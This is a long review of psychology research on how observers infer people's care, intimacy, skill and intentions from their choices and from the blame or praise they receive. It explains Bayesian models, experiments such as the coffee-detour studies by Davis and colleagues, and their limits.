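The expectation depends on what Ann knows about Ben's tastes, so the same choice can lead participants to opposite conclusions. Suppose she prefers brownies. If she doesn't know what Ben likes and takes one of each, participants conclude that she cares about him. If she takes both brownies, they conclude that she mostly cares about herself. But if she knows that Ben prefers cupcakes, taking two brownies suits them both, and participants conclude that she cares about his preferences as well as her own. If she takes one of each instead, she leaves Ben with a brownie he doesn't particularly want, and participants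 think she doesn't care about him.

The model could explain the first pair of judgments only after the researchers added diminishing returns. Suppose Ann expects a first treat of either kind to give Ben 4 units of pleasure on average. If a second treat of the same kind is just as good, any two treats are worth 8 to him, and her choice reveals nothing. If the second is worth only half as much, two of the same kind are worth 6 and one of each is still worth 8, so leaving him one of each is considerate.

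Forty adults took part in each of four experiments. In the first, participants rated how much the agent valued each person's preferences in 24 trials, and the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.89 with their average ratings. The second experiment presented tastes as records of past purchases and described the agent as choosing for themselves, without mentioning that the agent had to share. In the third, the agent didn't know which co-worker would come next, so participants could only rate the agent's attitude to people in general. The table gives the correlations for the second and third experiments.

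| Model | Tastes shown by past purchases | Unknown co-worker |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| No diminishing returns | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Only what the agent gave up | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Only what the other person got | 0.01 | 0.35 |

The model based only on sacrifice fails when Ann takes the brownies and Ben wants the cupcakes. She gives up nothing, so the model classifies her as selfish, but participants recognised that she could be considerate without making a sacrifice. An act that requires no sacrifice can therefore still show that the agent was thinking about someone, although only a sacrifice sets a lower limit on the agent's regard for that person.

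The correlations for past purchases may somewhat overstate how well the model fits. Isaac Davis and colleagues used the model's predictions to pick 25 of 1,386 trials, with agents ranging from very selfish to very altruistic. A wide range tends to raise correlations. This is less of a concern for the co-worker experiment, which used every combination of the variables and gave similar results.

In the fourth experiment, participants were told how much an agent cared about the other person and had to infer what the agent knew. The agent chose between burgers, which she preferred, and veggie wraps. When an agent who cared more about the other person took both burgers, participants thought she probably believed that the other person wanted the wraps. When a selfish agent did the same, they thought she probably didn't know what the other person liked. Participants' judgments had a correlation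 of 0.91 with the model's predictions, which fell to 0.56 without the assumption that people who care about others are more likely to know their tastes. Observers seem to treat knowing what someone likes as a sign of caring about them, and a single weight on the other person's reward doesn't include this.

### How much does this person value me?

People often want to know how much someone cares about them in particular. Psychologists call this the welfare-tradeoff ratio, the weight a person puts on someone else's welfare relative to their own. A partner with a ratio of 0.5 towards you would give up 4 euros so that you could have 10, but would not give up 6.

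Quillien (2021) illustrates the idea in *A computational framework for social valuation inference* with a housemate who takes your only can of soda. In one version, he has just come back from a long run, the water is off, and he drinks the whole can. In the other, he has been for a short walk, takes two sips and throws the rest away. You lose one can either way, but most people find the second version more annoying. In that version, the housemate took your soda for almost no benefit to himself, so he must put very little weight on your welfare.

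In Quillien's experiments, participants saw some of a partner's decisions about whether to benefit themselves or the participant, and then predicted the partner's other decisions. Their predictions closely tracked those of a Bayesian ideal observer, which draws the best possible inferences from the evidence. The ideal observer's estimates of how much the partner valued the participant also predicted how angry the participant was, even when different partners had cost participants the same amount. Someone who sees that anger may therefore be able to infer how little the partner valued the participant.

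Quillien also asked which decisions people would most like to see. When a partner can keep some money or give you 10 euros, the informative decisions are those you can't predict. Suppose you think her ratio is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and that she chooses consistently. If she has to give up 5 euros, either decision rules out half the possibilities, which gives you one bit of information. If she has to give up only 1 euro, she will almost certainly do it, and the expected information is about 0.47 bits. Quillien's participants tended to pick the decisions that would be most informative to the ideal observer.

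*Children seek out observations that can reveal a partner's generosity* (Schlingloff-Nemecz, Quillien and Ruggeri, 2026) adapted this task for 97 children aged 6 to 12. The children broadly followed the model in their choices, but gave too little weight to prior information about how the partner was likely to behave. So by middle childhood, people seem to have a reasonable idea of which decisions are worth watching.

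Other evidence suggests that people care about the ratio itself, not only about what it tells them they will receive. Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues cite experiments in which people preferred a partner who shared a large part of a small sum over one who shared a small part of a large sum, even when the second gave them more. This preference makes sense if the partners' wealth may change but their regard for you is likely to last. The same gift can reveal quite different values, depending on how much the giver had.

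### The same act in different relationships

A weight on someone's welfare doesn't cover everything that matters in a relationship. Colleagues may care a lot about each other's success and still not want to drink from the same cup. Chen and colleagues add this discomfort to the cost of an act:

U(act) = reward − effort − risk × (1 − intimacy)^γ

Risk here means how much an act exposes two people to each other, physically or emotionally, and intimacy runs from 0 for the most formal relationship to 1 for the closest. The exponent γ controls how quickly intimacy reduces discomfort. The full formula also has a weight on each part. The model treats the two people as a single agent, so it doesn't cover cases where one is reluctant.

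Their running example is two people at a food truck with one burrito between them. They can walk away, fetch a knife and cut it in half, or take turns biting it. For an illustration, suppose the burrito is worth 4 units to a hungry pair and 1 to a pair who don't much want it, and fetching the knife costs 2. Taking bites from the same burrito costs colleagues 3 units of discomfort and a couple only 0.5. With τ = 1 and even odds to begin with, an observer should give these probabilities that the pair really wanted the burrito:

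| Relationship | After they bite from the same burrito | After they walk away |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| Couple | 0.59 | 0.07 |

Colleagues who share bites must have been hungry enough to put up with the awkwardness, whereas a couple might share a burrito they hardly want. Walking away is stronger evidence of low desire in the couple, because sharing would have been easy for them. An observer can also use the same numbers to infer the relationship. If the observer thinks the pair is equally likely to be colleagues or a couple, sharing bites raises the probability of a couple to 0.77 when they are known to be hungry and 0.86 when they are not. The increase is smaller for a hungry pair because hunger partly explains why they shared.

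Chen and colleagues tested the model in six experiments with 1,554 adults in the United States. Participants read short stories, such as one about two people at a basketball game who can afford only one hot dog, and gave ratings before and after learning what the pair did. In two experiments, participants knew the pair's relationship and inferred how much the two wanted the food. In two others, they inferred the relationship from how much the pair wanted it. The last two repeated both tasks with other kinds of exposure, such as sharing a towel or a sleeping bag, or comparing salaries. The researchers had a language model list what else each pair might have done and rate the options for reward, effort and risk, so they didn't have to specify these themselves.

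People's judgments changed in the ways the model predicts. They took sharing as stronger evidence of desire in formal relationships, and risky sharing as weaker evidence of intimacy when the pair badly wanted the food or had no easy alternative. Some participants also guessed whether a knife was nearby, and they were more inclined to think it was far away when a formal pair ate from the same food. The model's correlations with average changes in judgment were 0.991 for the experiments in which people knew the relationship, 0.987 for those in which they inferred it, and 0.988 for the experiments without food. The correlation for the experiments without food was still 0.977 when the weights were estimated only from the food stories.

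Chen and colleagues compared the full model with one that leaves out discomfort and one that includes only discomfort. The model without discomfort can't infer relationships, and the model with only discomfort can't infer desires, so each fails badly on some of the tasks. It is fairer to compare the full model with whichever simpler model can do the task, and those comparisons show only small gains. For desire judgments in the first experiment, adding discomfort improved the log-likelihood of new answers by only 0.08 per participant. Adding reward and effort improved it by the same amount for relationship judgments when people knew how hard it was to get a knife. Individual answers also varied widely. The pair's actions and the relationship or desire described in the story together accounted for only 21% to 48% of the variation, depending on the experiment and the question.

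The researchers also departed from their preregistered plan in five ways, three of which bear on these comparisons. They had planned to judge the models mainly by log-likelihood but gave priority to correlations of averages. They added a rule that gives some alternatives more weight when an act is surprising. They also gave the model without discomfort the same lists of alternatives as the full model, although they had planned to generate its lists without mentioning the relationship. Under the original plan, the model with discomfort predicted individual answers no better than the one without it in two of the three experiments on desire. The average judgments still show that people take the relationship into account, since the model without discomfort predicts almost no difference between formal and intimate pairs. But the very high correlations overstate how well the model predicts any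 one observer.

All the participants judged familiar American situations. In some places, acquaintances eat from a common dish or greet each other with a kiss, and an observer from elsewhere could mistake them for close friends. Chen and colleagues suggest, but haven't yet tested, that cultures differ in which acts count as risky, while intimacy makes risky acts more comfortable everywhere.

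## Who was blamed more: inferences from everyday stories

The observers in those experiments could see what people chose. Someone who hears only who was blamed needs to know what makes people praise and blame each other. Davis and colleagues sort the known influences on these judgments into two components. One is the act's causal role (how much it contributed to the outcome), and the other is what the act reveals about the agent, such as their skill or what they wanted.

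### A good save and a lucky guess

In *Lucky or clever?*, Gerstenberg, Ullman and colleagues (2018) found that whether people get more credit for an unexpected success depends on what the success reveals. Of their 83 participants, 41 judged goalkeepers facing a penalty, and 42 judged game-show contestants guessing which colour a spinner would land on. Participants were told the odds, such as that a striker shot right 80% of the time or that yellow covered 80% of the spinner. They then rated how much credit or blame each goalkeeper or contestant deserved.

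When the agent failed, participants in both groups gave more blame the less likely the agent's choice had been to succeed. When the agent succeeded, participants gave goalkeepers more credit for saving a shot to the unlikely side than to the likely side. They gave contestants some credit for correctly guessing the unlikely colour, but less than for guessing the likely one.

In the researchers' model, the evaluator considers three types of agent. An average agent follows the odds, a skilled agent can tell what will happen this time, and an unskilled agent has the same cues but misreads them. The evaluator gives credit to the extent that a success raises their expectations of how well the agent will do in future. For an illustration, suppose that 30% of goalkeepers are skilled and 10% unskilled, whereas no contestants are skilled and 30% are unskilled. With the amount of randomness that the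 researchers fitted, the evaluator's beliefs after a success would be:

| Success | Probability the agent is skilled | Probability the agent is unskilled |
|---|---|---|
| Goalkeeper, likely side | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| Goalkeeper, unlikely side | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| Contestant, likely colour | 0 | 0.10 |
| Contestant, unlikely colour | 0 | 0.21 |

Saving a shot to the unlikely side is good evidence of skill, but correctly guessing an unlikely colour can't show skill, so it suggests that the contestant bets badly and got lucky. An observer who hears that someone was highly praised should therefore guess that the goalkeeper dived to the unlikely side, but that the contestant picked the likely colour. However, the odds affected blame much more than credit, so blame is probably the better guide to what the person chose.

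The full model combines this change in expectations with the causal role of the act. In some stories, a gardener chose a fertilizer for a flower that would have grown with either one. Participants held an agent more responsible when the agent's choice made a difference, and the two components had equal weight in the fitted model.

### Surprise and importance

In *Predicting responsibility judgments from dispositional inferences and causal attributions*, Langenhoff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2021) measured the two components separately. They described committees of five politicians voting on a policy, and asked 40 people how surprising and how important one member's vote was. These ratings accurately predicted how responsible another group held the same politicians.

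A surprising vote suggests that the politician had a personal reason for it. Participants were surprised when someone backed the other party's policy, and about 10 points more surprised (on a 100-point scale) when all the other members opposed the policy than when one colleague also voted for it. Participants judged a vote's importance partly by how close it came to deciding the outcome, but also by how many others contributed. They rated a vote that carried a policy alone about 22 points more important than one of five votes that were all needed, although in both cases the policy would have failed without that vote.

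When the policies were morally bad, such as bringing back corporal punishment in schools, surprise mattered more for how wrong people thought a vote was, and importance mattered more for how responsible they held the voter. So an observer learns more about a politician's preferences from hearing that the politician's vote was wrong than from hearing that the politician was responsible for the result.

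Effort can also reveal what someone wanted. In *Moral dynamics*, Sosa, Ullman and colleagues (2021) studied moral judgments of animated figures that could harm each other. Some earlier researchers had proposed that people judge such scenes directly from visual features, such as how far a figure travels to push another into danger. In an earlier manuscript, Sosa and colleagues argue that distance matters because it takes effort, and that someone who makes a great effort to cause harm must want it badly. Their model therefore counts only effort spent on the harm and ignores, for example, running in circles beforehand. The published model also includes the causal role of the act.

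Effort can raise or lower blame. People blame a student more for a failed project if the student made little effort, but they blame an attacker more if the attacker made a great effort. The observer therefore has to know whether the result was good or bad.

The path model of blame (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2012) puts these considerations in order. If an evaluator believes the agent acted intentionally, they consider the agent's reasons, and good reasons reduce the blame. If they believe the act was unintentional, they ask whether the agent should have prevented the outcome and whether the agent could have. An observer who hears someone heavily blamed for an accident can therefore infer that this person probably had both the duty and the ability to prevent it. The model doesn't specify how much blame each answer adds. In *A Theory of Blame* (2014), the same researchers acknowledge that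 no theory of this kind yet made quantitative predictions. The computational models try to make them.

### Fifteen stories

Davis and colleagues tested whether people can use this knowledge in reverse. They recruited 50 adults online and gave them 15 short stories, three for each of five influences on blame. In each story, something went wrong and one character blamed another either more or less than a third character. Participants then answered a question such as "Who is stronger?" by clicking one of two names. The story of Andrew's failed group project was one of the three about effort. The table gives one story for each influence.

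| Influence | Story | Predicted answer about the person blamed more |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Someone with a flat tire asks two people for help, and neither helps | Is better at fixing tires |
| Effort | Two people phone to make an appointment for someone else, and both hang up before anyone answers | Waited a few minutes, while the other waited for hours |
| Knowledge | Two people bring snacks containing peanuts to a picnic with someone who is allergic to them | Knew about the allergy |
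| Intention | Two people eat someone's packed lunch, on different days | Ate it on purpose |
| Social role | Two people refuse to help someone move | Is the closer friend |

Participants picked the predicted person in 13.16 of the 15 stories on average, where guessing would give 7.5. For each story, a majority picked the predicted person. The researchers had randomized the names, whether the story mentioned more or less blame, and which way round the question was asked, so participants couldn't have achieved this result by always choosing the person described as blamed.

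### What the answers reveal about values

Intention is the most direct evidence of what someone values. Someone who eats a colleague's lunch on purpose has put their own meal ahead of the colleague's, but taking it by mistake may only be careless. Waiting on hold for hours is also evidence of caring, though someone who hangs up after a few minutes may just have had less time.

An agent's ability and knowledge change what an act reveals about their values. Suppose fixing the tire takes a skilled person 1 unit of effort and an unskilled person 4. Helping is worth 3 units to someone who cares about the driver and nothing to someone who doesn't. With τ = 1 in the softmax rule and even prior odds that the person cares, a refusal lowers the probability of caring to 0.14 for the skilled person but only to 0.43 for the unskilled person. This could explain why people blame the skilled person more.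 An observer who infers from the blame that someone was good with tires therefore also has a reason to think that person didn't much want to help.

Closeness is harder to interpret because close friends usually care about each other, but in these stories the closer friend gets more blame for not acting like a close friend. The observer should become more confident that the two were close, but less confident that the friend cares as much as a close friend normally would.

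Closeness can also reduce blame. Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, review studies in which people judged the same wrongdoing less harshly when a friend or relative had done it than when a stranger had. Perhaps friendship increases blame for breaking the duties of friendship and reduces it for other offences. If so, an observer needs to know the kind of offence before inferring closeness from blame.

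### Limits of a choice between two people

The score of 13.16 measures how often people chose the predicted person, not how sure they were. A participant who thinks George is 55% likely to be the slacker will probably click the same name as someone who is 95% sure. Davis and colleagues acknowledge that this experiment tests only the direction of people's inferences, not their strength.

Participants may also have used a shortcut. The results rule out the simplest one, assuming the worst about whoever got more blame. In the six stories about ability and friendship, the predicted answer is that the person blamed more was stronger, taller, more skilled or a closer friend. Someone who always gave that person the less flattering description would have got all six wrong and scored at most 9. But a participant could have learned a separate association for each influence, such as that people who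 don't try get blamed, and given all the predicted answers without weighing probabilities. Varying the prior could distinguish the two explanations, for instance by saying that George is usually the hardest worker in the class. A Bayesian observer would then be less sure that he had slacked, while someone relying on the association would give the same answer.

Participants could also tell from each question which explanation to consider. In one story, two people refuse to help carry a heavy couch, and the question is who is stronger. In the story about moving, the question is who is the closer friend. The situations are so similar that either question would have suited both stories. In everyday life, an observer hears the blame without being asked a question about it.

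Suppose Tom and Sara both refuse to carry the couch, and the observer knows nothing about either of them. The owner would blame Tom more with probability 0.9 if he is both stronger and a closer friend than Sara, 0.5 if he is only one of these, and 0.1 if he is neither. Hearing that the owner blames Tom more raises the probability that he is stronger from 0.5 to 0.70, and the probability that he is the closer friend by the same amount. If the observer then learns that Sara is the closer friend, the probability that Tom is stronger rises to 0.83, because friendship can't explain why he was blamed more. If the observer instead learns that Tom is the closer friend, the probability that he is stronger falls to 0.64. The stories don't test whether people adjust their inferences this way.

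An observer must also consider what the evaluator knew. In one story, two players step on a teammate who has fallen during a soccer game, and the teammate blames one of them more. The teammate may not know who did it on purpose, in which case the blame reveals only whom they suspect. Only three of the 15 stories mention that the evaluator later found out what had happened.

All the stories were about blame, and praise may not support the same inferences. In *Blame the skilled*, Gerstenberg, Ejova and Lagnado asked people to judge teams of darts players. People blamed skilled players more than unskilled ones for losses, but the credit they gave for wins did not reliably depend on skill. An observer might therefore learn something about a player's skill from the blame they got, but very little from the credit.

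### When the wish to blame comes first

The psychologist Mark Alicke argues that evaluators often want to blame someone before they have worked out what happened, the reverse of the order assumed so far. In his culpable control model, as Langenhoff and colleagues describe it, strong negative emotions produce an immediate desire to blame someone, which biases the evaluator's view of what happened. The evaluator may then exaggerate how much a disliked person contributed to the outcome.

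Alicke's best-known evidence comes from a story about a driver who causes an accident while speeding home to hide either an anniversary gift or cocaine. According to Kupfer and colleagues, people attributed worse mental states, such as recklessness or selfishness, to the driver hiding cocaine, although the act and the outcome were the same.

A Bayesian could reply that a man with cocaine to hide may well be more reckless than a man with a gift, so part of the difference in blame could reflect a sensible inference about character. This reply is weaker when evaluators also judge that the disliked driver did more to cause the same collision, because his motive doesn't affect the physics.

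Kupfer and colleagues raise a different problem. Harmful outcomes increase blame and punishment but have little effect on how wrong people think an act was. If a bad outcome made people want to condemn the agent and change their view of the agent's intentions to match, the outcome should affect all three judgments. Kneer and Machery (2019) also argue that people judge an unlucky agent more harshly because they infer more negligence, not because the outcome affects their moral judgment directly. Kupfer and colleagues accept that this explains much of the effect, but find evidence that outcomes also affect judgments directly, especially those about punishment.

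Malle and colleagues stress that an evaluator needs warrant, or grounds, for blame, which presumably limits how far a wish to blame can go. Spellman's *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals* takes a middle position, in which blame and causal reasoning repeatedly influence each other. This seems the most plausible view, since an evaluator could easily begin with a suspicion, look for evidence and then revise both. It would also make the observer's task harder, because evaluators would have no fixed way of getting from the facts to blame.

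If Alicke is even partly right, an observer who takes blame at face value will misjudge what caused it. Someone who hears that the driver was badly to blame, but doesn't know about the cocaine, will imagine worse driving than there was. Someone who knows about the cocaine may count it twice, once as evidence of the man's character and again through the blame it produced. Asking the evaluator for details may not help, because the evaluator may sincerely believe a distorted account and repeat it.

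Agreement among evaluators is also weaker evidence when their judgments aren't independent. Suppose each of three people would blame the driver heavily with probability 0.8 if he drove recklessly and 0.3 if he didn't. If they judge independently and all blame him, an observer who started at even odds should be 95% sure that he was reckless. If they share the same emotional reaction and so always agree, three judgments provide no more evidence than one, and the probability should be only 0.73. It should be lower still if the cocaine would have made them blame him however he drove.

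### Which judgments reveal intentions

Hearing that an act was wrong is better evidence of bad intentions than hearing that the agent was to blame. Kupfer and colleagues report that people judge how wrong an act was mainly by what the agent wanted and believed, so they may consider a failed attempt to cause harm just as wrong as a successful one. Blame and punishment depend more on what happened, so an agent who meant no harm can still receive a good deal of both.

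Judgments of character can reveal motives even when nobody thinks the act was wrong. In one study that Kupfer and colleagues describe, people thought worse of a chief executive who asked for a marble table engraved with their own likeness than of one who asked for a cash bonus, though they considered neither request wrong. Praise depends less on intentions than blame does, and people often praise agents for good results outside their control. But they praise the same help more when it seems to come from a real wish to help than when it comes from self-interest. High praise is therefore some evidence of good motives, but weak evidence that the agent had much control over the result.

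Blame also depends on the evaluator's circumstances. In experiments that Kupfer and colleagues review, people doing another mental task at the same time could still tell accidents from deliberate harm, but they judged the accidents more harshly than people without the extra task. Adults aged about 60 to 90 also condemn accidental harm more than younger adults do, apparently because they are more inclined to see it as careless. Kupfer and colleagues propose that people consider intentions when the benefits of an accurate judgment outweigh the effort and social risk of working them out. This fits much of the evidence, but the benefits, effort and risk are hard to measure independently, so the theory could fit many different results.

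Group loyalty has a similar effect. In a study in the United States, strong political partisans reduced their blame less for members of the other party than for members of their own after learning that an offence was accidental or that the offender had a good reason for it. An observer should therefore be slower to rule out an accident when a partisan blames an opponent than when the same person blames an ally.

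## Praise for fetching coffee: inferring effort and care

The fifteen stories were all about blame and tested only the direction of people's inferences. In their second experiment, Davis and colleagues studied praise and quantified effort. Their model can therefore predict how much praise an act will receive, and how confident an observer should be about the act after hearing the praise.

In each scenario, an employee (the agent) picks up a coffee for a co-worker on the way to the office. A map of seven by seven squares shows the agent's home, the coffee shop, the office and the path the agent took. Crossing a quiet square takes 1 unit of effort and crossing a busy one takes 3. On every map, the co-worker would have had no coffee without the agent, so the agent's causal role stays the same and only the effort varies.

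### What the coffee cost

On one map, the employee crosses twenty quiet squares and one busy square, for a total cost of 23. But the employee had to get to work anyway, and the direct route would have cost 13. Fetching the coffee therefore added only 10 units. If people don't pay costs that exceed their rewards, as the naive utility calculus assumes, the employee must value the co-worker's benefit at more than 10:

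R(co-worker gets coffee) > C(path taken) − C(direct path)

The right-hand side is the additional cost, the effort an agent spent beyond what their own goals alone would have required. The model assumes that praise is proportional to the value R that an evaluator infers, and measures R by the additional cost.

The extra effort gives only a lower limit on R. An employee whose coffee shop is right on the way to work might value the co-worker enormously and never have had a chance to show it. Suppose an evaluator thinks R is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 30, which gives an average of 15. Seeing no detour leaves that average unchanged, while a detour of 10 rules out everything below 10 and raises it to 20. An evaluator who praised people according to this average would give some praise even for a coffee that required no detour, and more for each unit of detour.

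Davis and colleagues compared three versions of the model. The action cost model counts the whole path, as if the employee would otherwise have stayed at home. The additional cost model counts only the detour. The full model gives each cost its own weight:

praise = constant + β₁ × total cost + β₂ × additional cost

All three versions have a constant when fitted to people's judgments.

### How much praise people gave

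In Experiment 2a, 50 adults acted as evaluators. They saw the employee's whole path on each of 48 maps and rated how much praise the employee deserved, from 0 (none) to 100 (a lot). Total costs ranged from 6 to 25 and additional costs from 0 to 22. The table shows how the models performed, including their predictions for a path that cost 23 when the direct route would have cost 13. Two maps had these costs, and their average ratings were 61 and 60.

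| Model | Prediction for costs of 23 and 13 | Correlation with average praise | Typical error in points | Participants it fitted best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action cost | 65 | 0.68 | 10.8 | 5 |
| Additional cost | 56 | 0.92 | 5.8 | 31 |
| Full | 60 | 0.93 | 5.3 | 13 |

(A model that predicts the same praise for every map fitted the remaining participant best.)

People clearly cared about the detour. The action cost model's correlation of 0.68 is weaker evidence that they cared about total cost than it seems, because longer paths tended to include longer detours. Total cost and detour cost had a correlation of 0.60 across the maps, so total cost would have predicted praise moderately well even if people had ignored it.

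Two maps show the difference. On one, the employee travelled 22 units, but the coffee shop was on the direct route. On the other, the employee travelled only 9 units, but 8 of them were for the coffee. Participants gave the second employee more praise (59 against 47).

Total effort still had some effect on praise. The full model predicted held-out answers better than the additional cost model by a margin more than three times its standard error. In the full model, each unit of total cost adds 0.61 points of praise and each unit of additional cost adds another 2.09. A unit of detour counts towards both, so it adds 2.70 points, compared with 0.61 for a unit of the ordinary commute. The credit for the commute is odd, because the employee would have made it without the coffee, so it reveals nothing about their regard for the co-worker. Participants may have given some credit for carrying a cup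 a long way, or they may have misjudged how short the direct route was.

Xiang, Landy and colleagues (2023), in *Actual and counterfactual effort contribute to responsibility attributions in collaborative tasks*, found a similar mixture in four experiments where 717 people judged how responsible each partner was for the result of a joint task. The model that best explained these judgments combined the effort partners actually made with counterfactual effort, which concerns whether a different effort could have changed the outcome. It also best explained a separate set of data from 99 people.

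Davis and colleagues cite this as support for counting both kinds of cost, but the two comparisons differ. In the joint tasks, evaluators ask what would have happened if someone had tried harder or less hard, which concerns the person's influence on the result. In the coffee task, they ask how much effort the employee would have spent without doing the favour, which concerns the employee's motive. Xiang and colleagues' results therefore support the general idea that people compare actual effort with an alternative, but don't show how much weight a detour should get.

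In *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions*, Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) again found that people valued both kinds of effort. The three language models they tested mostly judged agents by force, meaning how much the agents actually did. An observer who assumed that people judge by force would misread their praise, since a weak person who tries hard may produce very little force.

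### What the costs leave out

Employees who made no detour still got average ratings between 26 and 47. If praise depended only on the lower limit, they would get none, but an evaluator who estimates R would give them some, as in the earlier illustration. The employee also had to remember the co-worker and stop at the shop, and the model treats the stop as effortless. As with the choices between brownies and cupcakes, people seem willing to praise considerate acts that require little sacrifice.

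Three of the maps had identical costs, with a total of 18 and a detour of 12, yet participants gave them average ratings of 51, 53 and 70. None of the models can explain this difference, because each predicts the same rating for all three maps. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the highest rating runs from 64 to 75 and the other two end at 58 and 60. Participants had to compare the path with a direct route that the map didn't show, and some layouts may make a detour look longer than others.

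Praise may also level off as detours get longer. The five maps with a detour of 16 got an average praise rating of about 69, and the single map with a detour of 22 got 75. The additional cost model predicts an increase of 14 points, more than twice the observed increase. One map is not enough to establish the shape of the curve, but if praise does level off, an observer could learn little from very high praise about whether a detour was large or enormous.

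### From praise back to the path

To reverse the model, an observer needs a likelihood for each judgment they might hear. Davis and colleagues gave their observers three possible judgments: "low", "medium" and "high" praise. They rescaled the costs in Experiment 2a to run from 0 to 1 and placed the three labels at 0, 0.5 and 1. The likelihood of a label then follows a bell curve (a Gaussian) centred on the label's position:

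L(label | path) ∝ exp(−(cost − label)² ÷ (2σ²))

Here ∝ means "is proportional to", and σ is the standard deviation, which sets how loosely evaluators use the labels. Its best-fitting value was 0.4. The observer considers two paths, gives each a prior of 0.5 and applies Bayes' rule.

Take the additional cost model and, as an illustration, the two most different detours, 0 and 22. Their rescaled costs are 0 and 1. If the observer hears "high" praise, the likelihood is exp(−1 ÷ 0.32), or 0.044, for the path with no detour and 1 for the path with the long one. The probability of the long detour is

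1 ÷ (1 + 0.044) ≈ 0.96

Two of the maps had detours of 12 and 6, which make a weaker case. Their rescaled costs are 0.55 and 0.27, and the likelihoods of "high" praise are 0.52 and 0.19. The probability of the longer detour is 0.52 ÷ (0.52 + 0.19), or 0.73. The table gives the results for all three labels.

| Detours the observer considers | Probability of the longer detour after "low" praise | After "medium" praise | After "high" praise |
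|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 22 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| 6 and 12 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.73 |

"Medium" praise gives no information about the first pair, because it fits both extremes equally badly. It would be quite informative if one path had a moderate detour and the other had none.

In an office, people probably make small detours for each other more often than large ones. If the observer therefore gives the larger detour a prior probability of 0.2, "high" praise raises that to 0.85 in the first case but only to 0.41 in the second.

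### What people inferred

In Experiment 2b, another 50 adults acted as observers. They first practised by choosing a label for three paths, with detours of 25, 6 and 0. They then saw 36 pairs of paths. For each pair, they learned whether the co-worker had given the employee low, medium or high praise, and used a slider to say which path they thought the employee had taken. One end meant "definitely" the first path, the other "definitely" the second, and the middle "unsure".

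Davis and colleagues fitted only σ to these answers and kept the weights from Experiment 2a. They also tested what they call an empirical model, which skips the costs and uses the average praise that the first group gave each map. The average answers they publish give these approximate correlations:

| Model of the observer | Correlation with average inferences |
|---|---|
| Action cost | 0.82 |
| Additional cost | 0.78 |
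| Full | 0.84 |
| First group's praise judgments | 0.87 |

The most important result is that the empirical model, which used one group's judgments of praise and a single adjustable number, predicted fairly well what another group would infer from praise. This is good evidence for the general idea that observers ask which act would have deserved the praise they heard.

Individual pairs also show that observers noticed detours. In one pair, both paths cost 12, but one included a detour of 10 and the other had none. After hearing "high" praise, participants put the probability of the path with the detour at 0.78 on average. In the weaker illustration, both paths cost 15, with detours of 12 and 6, and participants put the probability of the path with the longer detour at 0.77. The additional cost model predicts 0.73. The action cost model predicts 0.50 for both pairs because the total costs are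 equal.

Other research suggests that people use rewards in much the same way. In the study reported in *Rewards influence how we judge others' effort*, harder tasks paid more. Participants used the size of a reward to judge how much effort someone had made, and relied on it more when judging other people than when judging themselves. This was sensible, because they couldn't fully observe the other person's effort and the reward carried information about it. But the rewards depended on task difficulty, so participants didn't have to work out how an evaluator thinks.

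### When judging and inferring disagree

In the table, the action cost model does slightly better than the additional cost model at predicting what people inferred from praise. This is surprising because the additional cost model was far better at predicting how people gave praise. In the researchers' analysis of individual answers, the action cost model also fitted 25 of the 50 participants best, compared with 16 for the full model and 9 for the additional cost model. People inferred more from the total length of a path than their own way of praising would justify.

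Path length and detour length usually give the same answer, because the longer path in a pair usually had the longer detour too. The longer path had the shorter detour in only four of the 36 trials. The table shows what the first group's praise implies an observer should conclude in those trials, and what the second group concluded.

| Praise the observer heard | Longer path (total cost, detour, average praise) | Shorter path (total cost, detour, average praise) | Probability of longer path implied by praise judgments | People's average answer |
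|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 22, 0, 47 | 9, 8, 59 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Medium | 22, 0, 47 | 9, 8, 59 | 0.48–0.52 | 0.37 |
| Low | 15, 0, 30 | 6, 4, 29 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Medium | 16, 0, 31 | 9, 6, 49 | 0.38 | 0.44 |

In the first row, people thought the more highly praised employee had probably taken the long path with no detour, although the first group had praised that employee less. The second row fits the same pattern: the first group's praise implies about even odds, but after "medium" praise people leaned away from the long path, as they would if they thought it deserved high praise. After "low" praise in the third row, people favoured the short path even though it had the only detour. In the last row, people's inferences were closer to what the first group's praise implies.

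This is weak evidence for a general preference for total length, because the trial in the first row accounts for most of the gap between the action cost and additional cost models. Without that trial, their correlations are about 0.85 and 0.84. The count of individual participants is broader evidence, but it may partly reflect how strong the models' predictions are. After "low" praise, the action cost model usually makes stronger predictions than the additional cost model, and people's answers were even stronger.

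Davis and colleagues suggest that mental load explains the mismatch. An evaluator has to imagine one direct route, whereas an observer has to imagine two, work out how much praise each path deserves and then compare them. Some observers may have saved effort by comparing only the drawn paths. In one trial that fits this explanation well, the two drawn paths were identical, so comparing them gave no basis for choosing a map. However, one map had a much shorter direct route available, which made 8 of the path's 15 units a detour. After hearing "low" praise, some participants firmly chose one map, some firmly chose the other, and many said they were unsure.

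The experiment also took longer than Experiment 2a, at 18 minutes on average compared with about 9, even though Experiment 2a had more trials. This doesn't show that observers were overloaded, because two maps take longer to read than one.

Another possible explanation is the layout of the task. Seeing two paths side by side makes the difference in length obvious, and people might give the longer path more credit even when they are only judging praise. Researchers could test this by asking evaluators to rate both maps of a pair on the same screen. If their praise then followed total length more closely, the mismatch would come mostly from the display rather than from reasoning backwards.

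Observers may also have assumed that the evaluator knew less than the participants in Experiment 2a, who gave praise themselves and could see where the employee lived. In Experiment 2b, the praise came from the co-worker, who might know that the employee had a long trip but not how short the direct route was. An observer who thinks the co-worker judges by total effort should use total effort to interpret the praise. The inference would then be sound but based on a different forward model. Telling participants that the co-worker knows both routes would separate this explanation from mental load.

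People may also have read the labels as comparisons. In one trial, the detours were 22 and 16, and the first group had rated both employees highly, at 75 and 67. "High" praise should barely distinguish them, and the empirical model gives the longer detour a probability of only 0.52, but participants gave it 0.80. They seem to have taken "high" to mean "the higher of these two". This would explain why people were often more confident than the models, but not why they chose the less praised path in the first row of the table.

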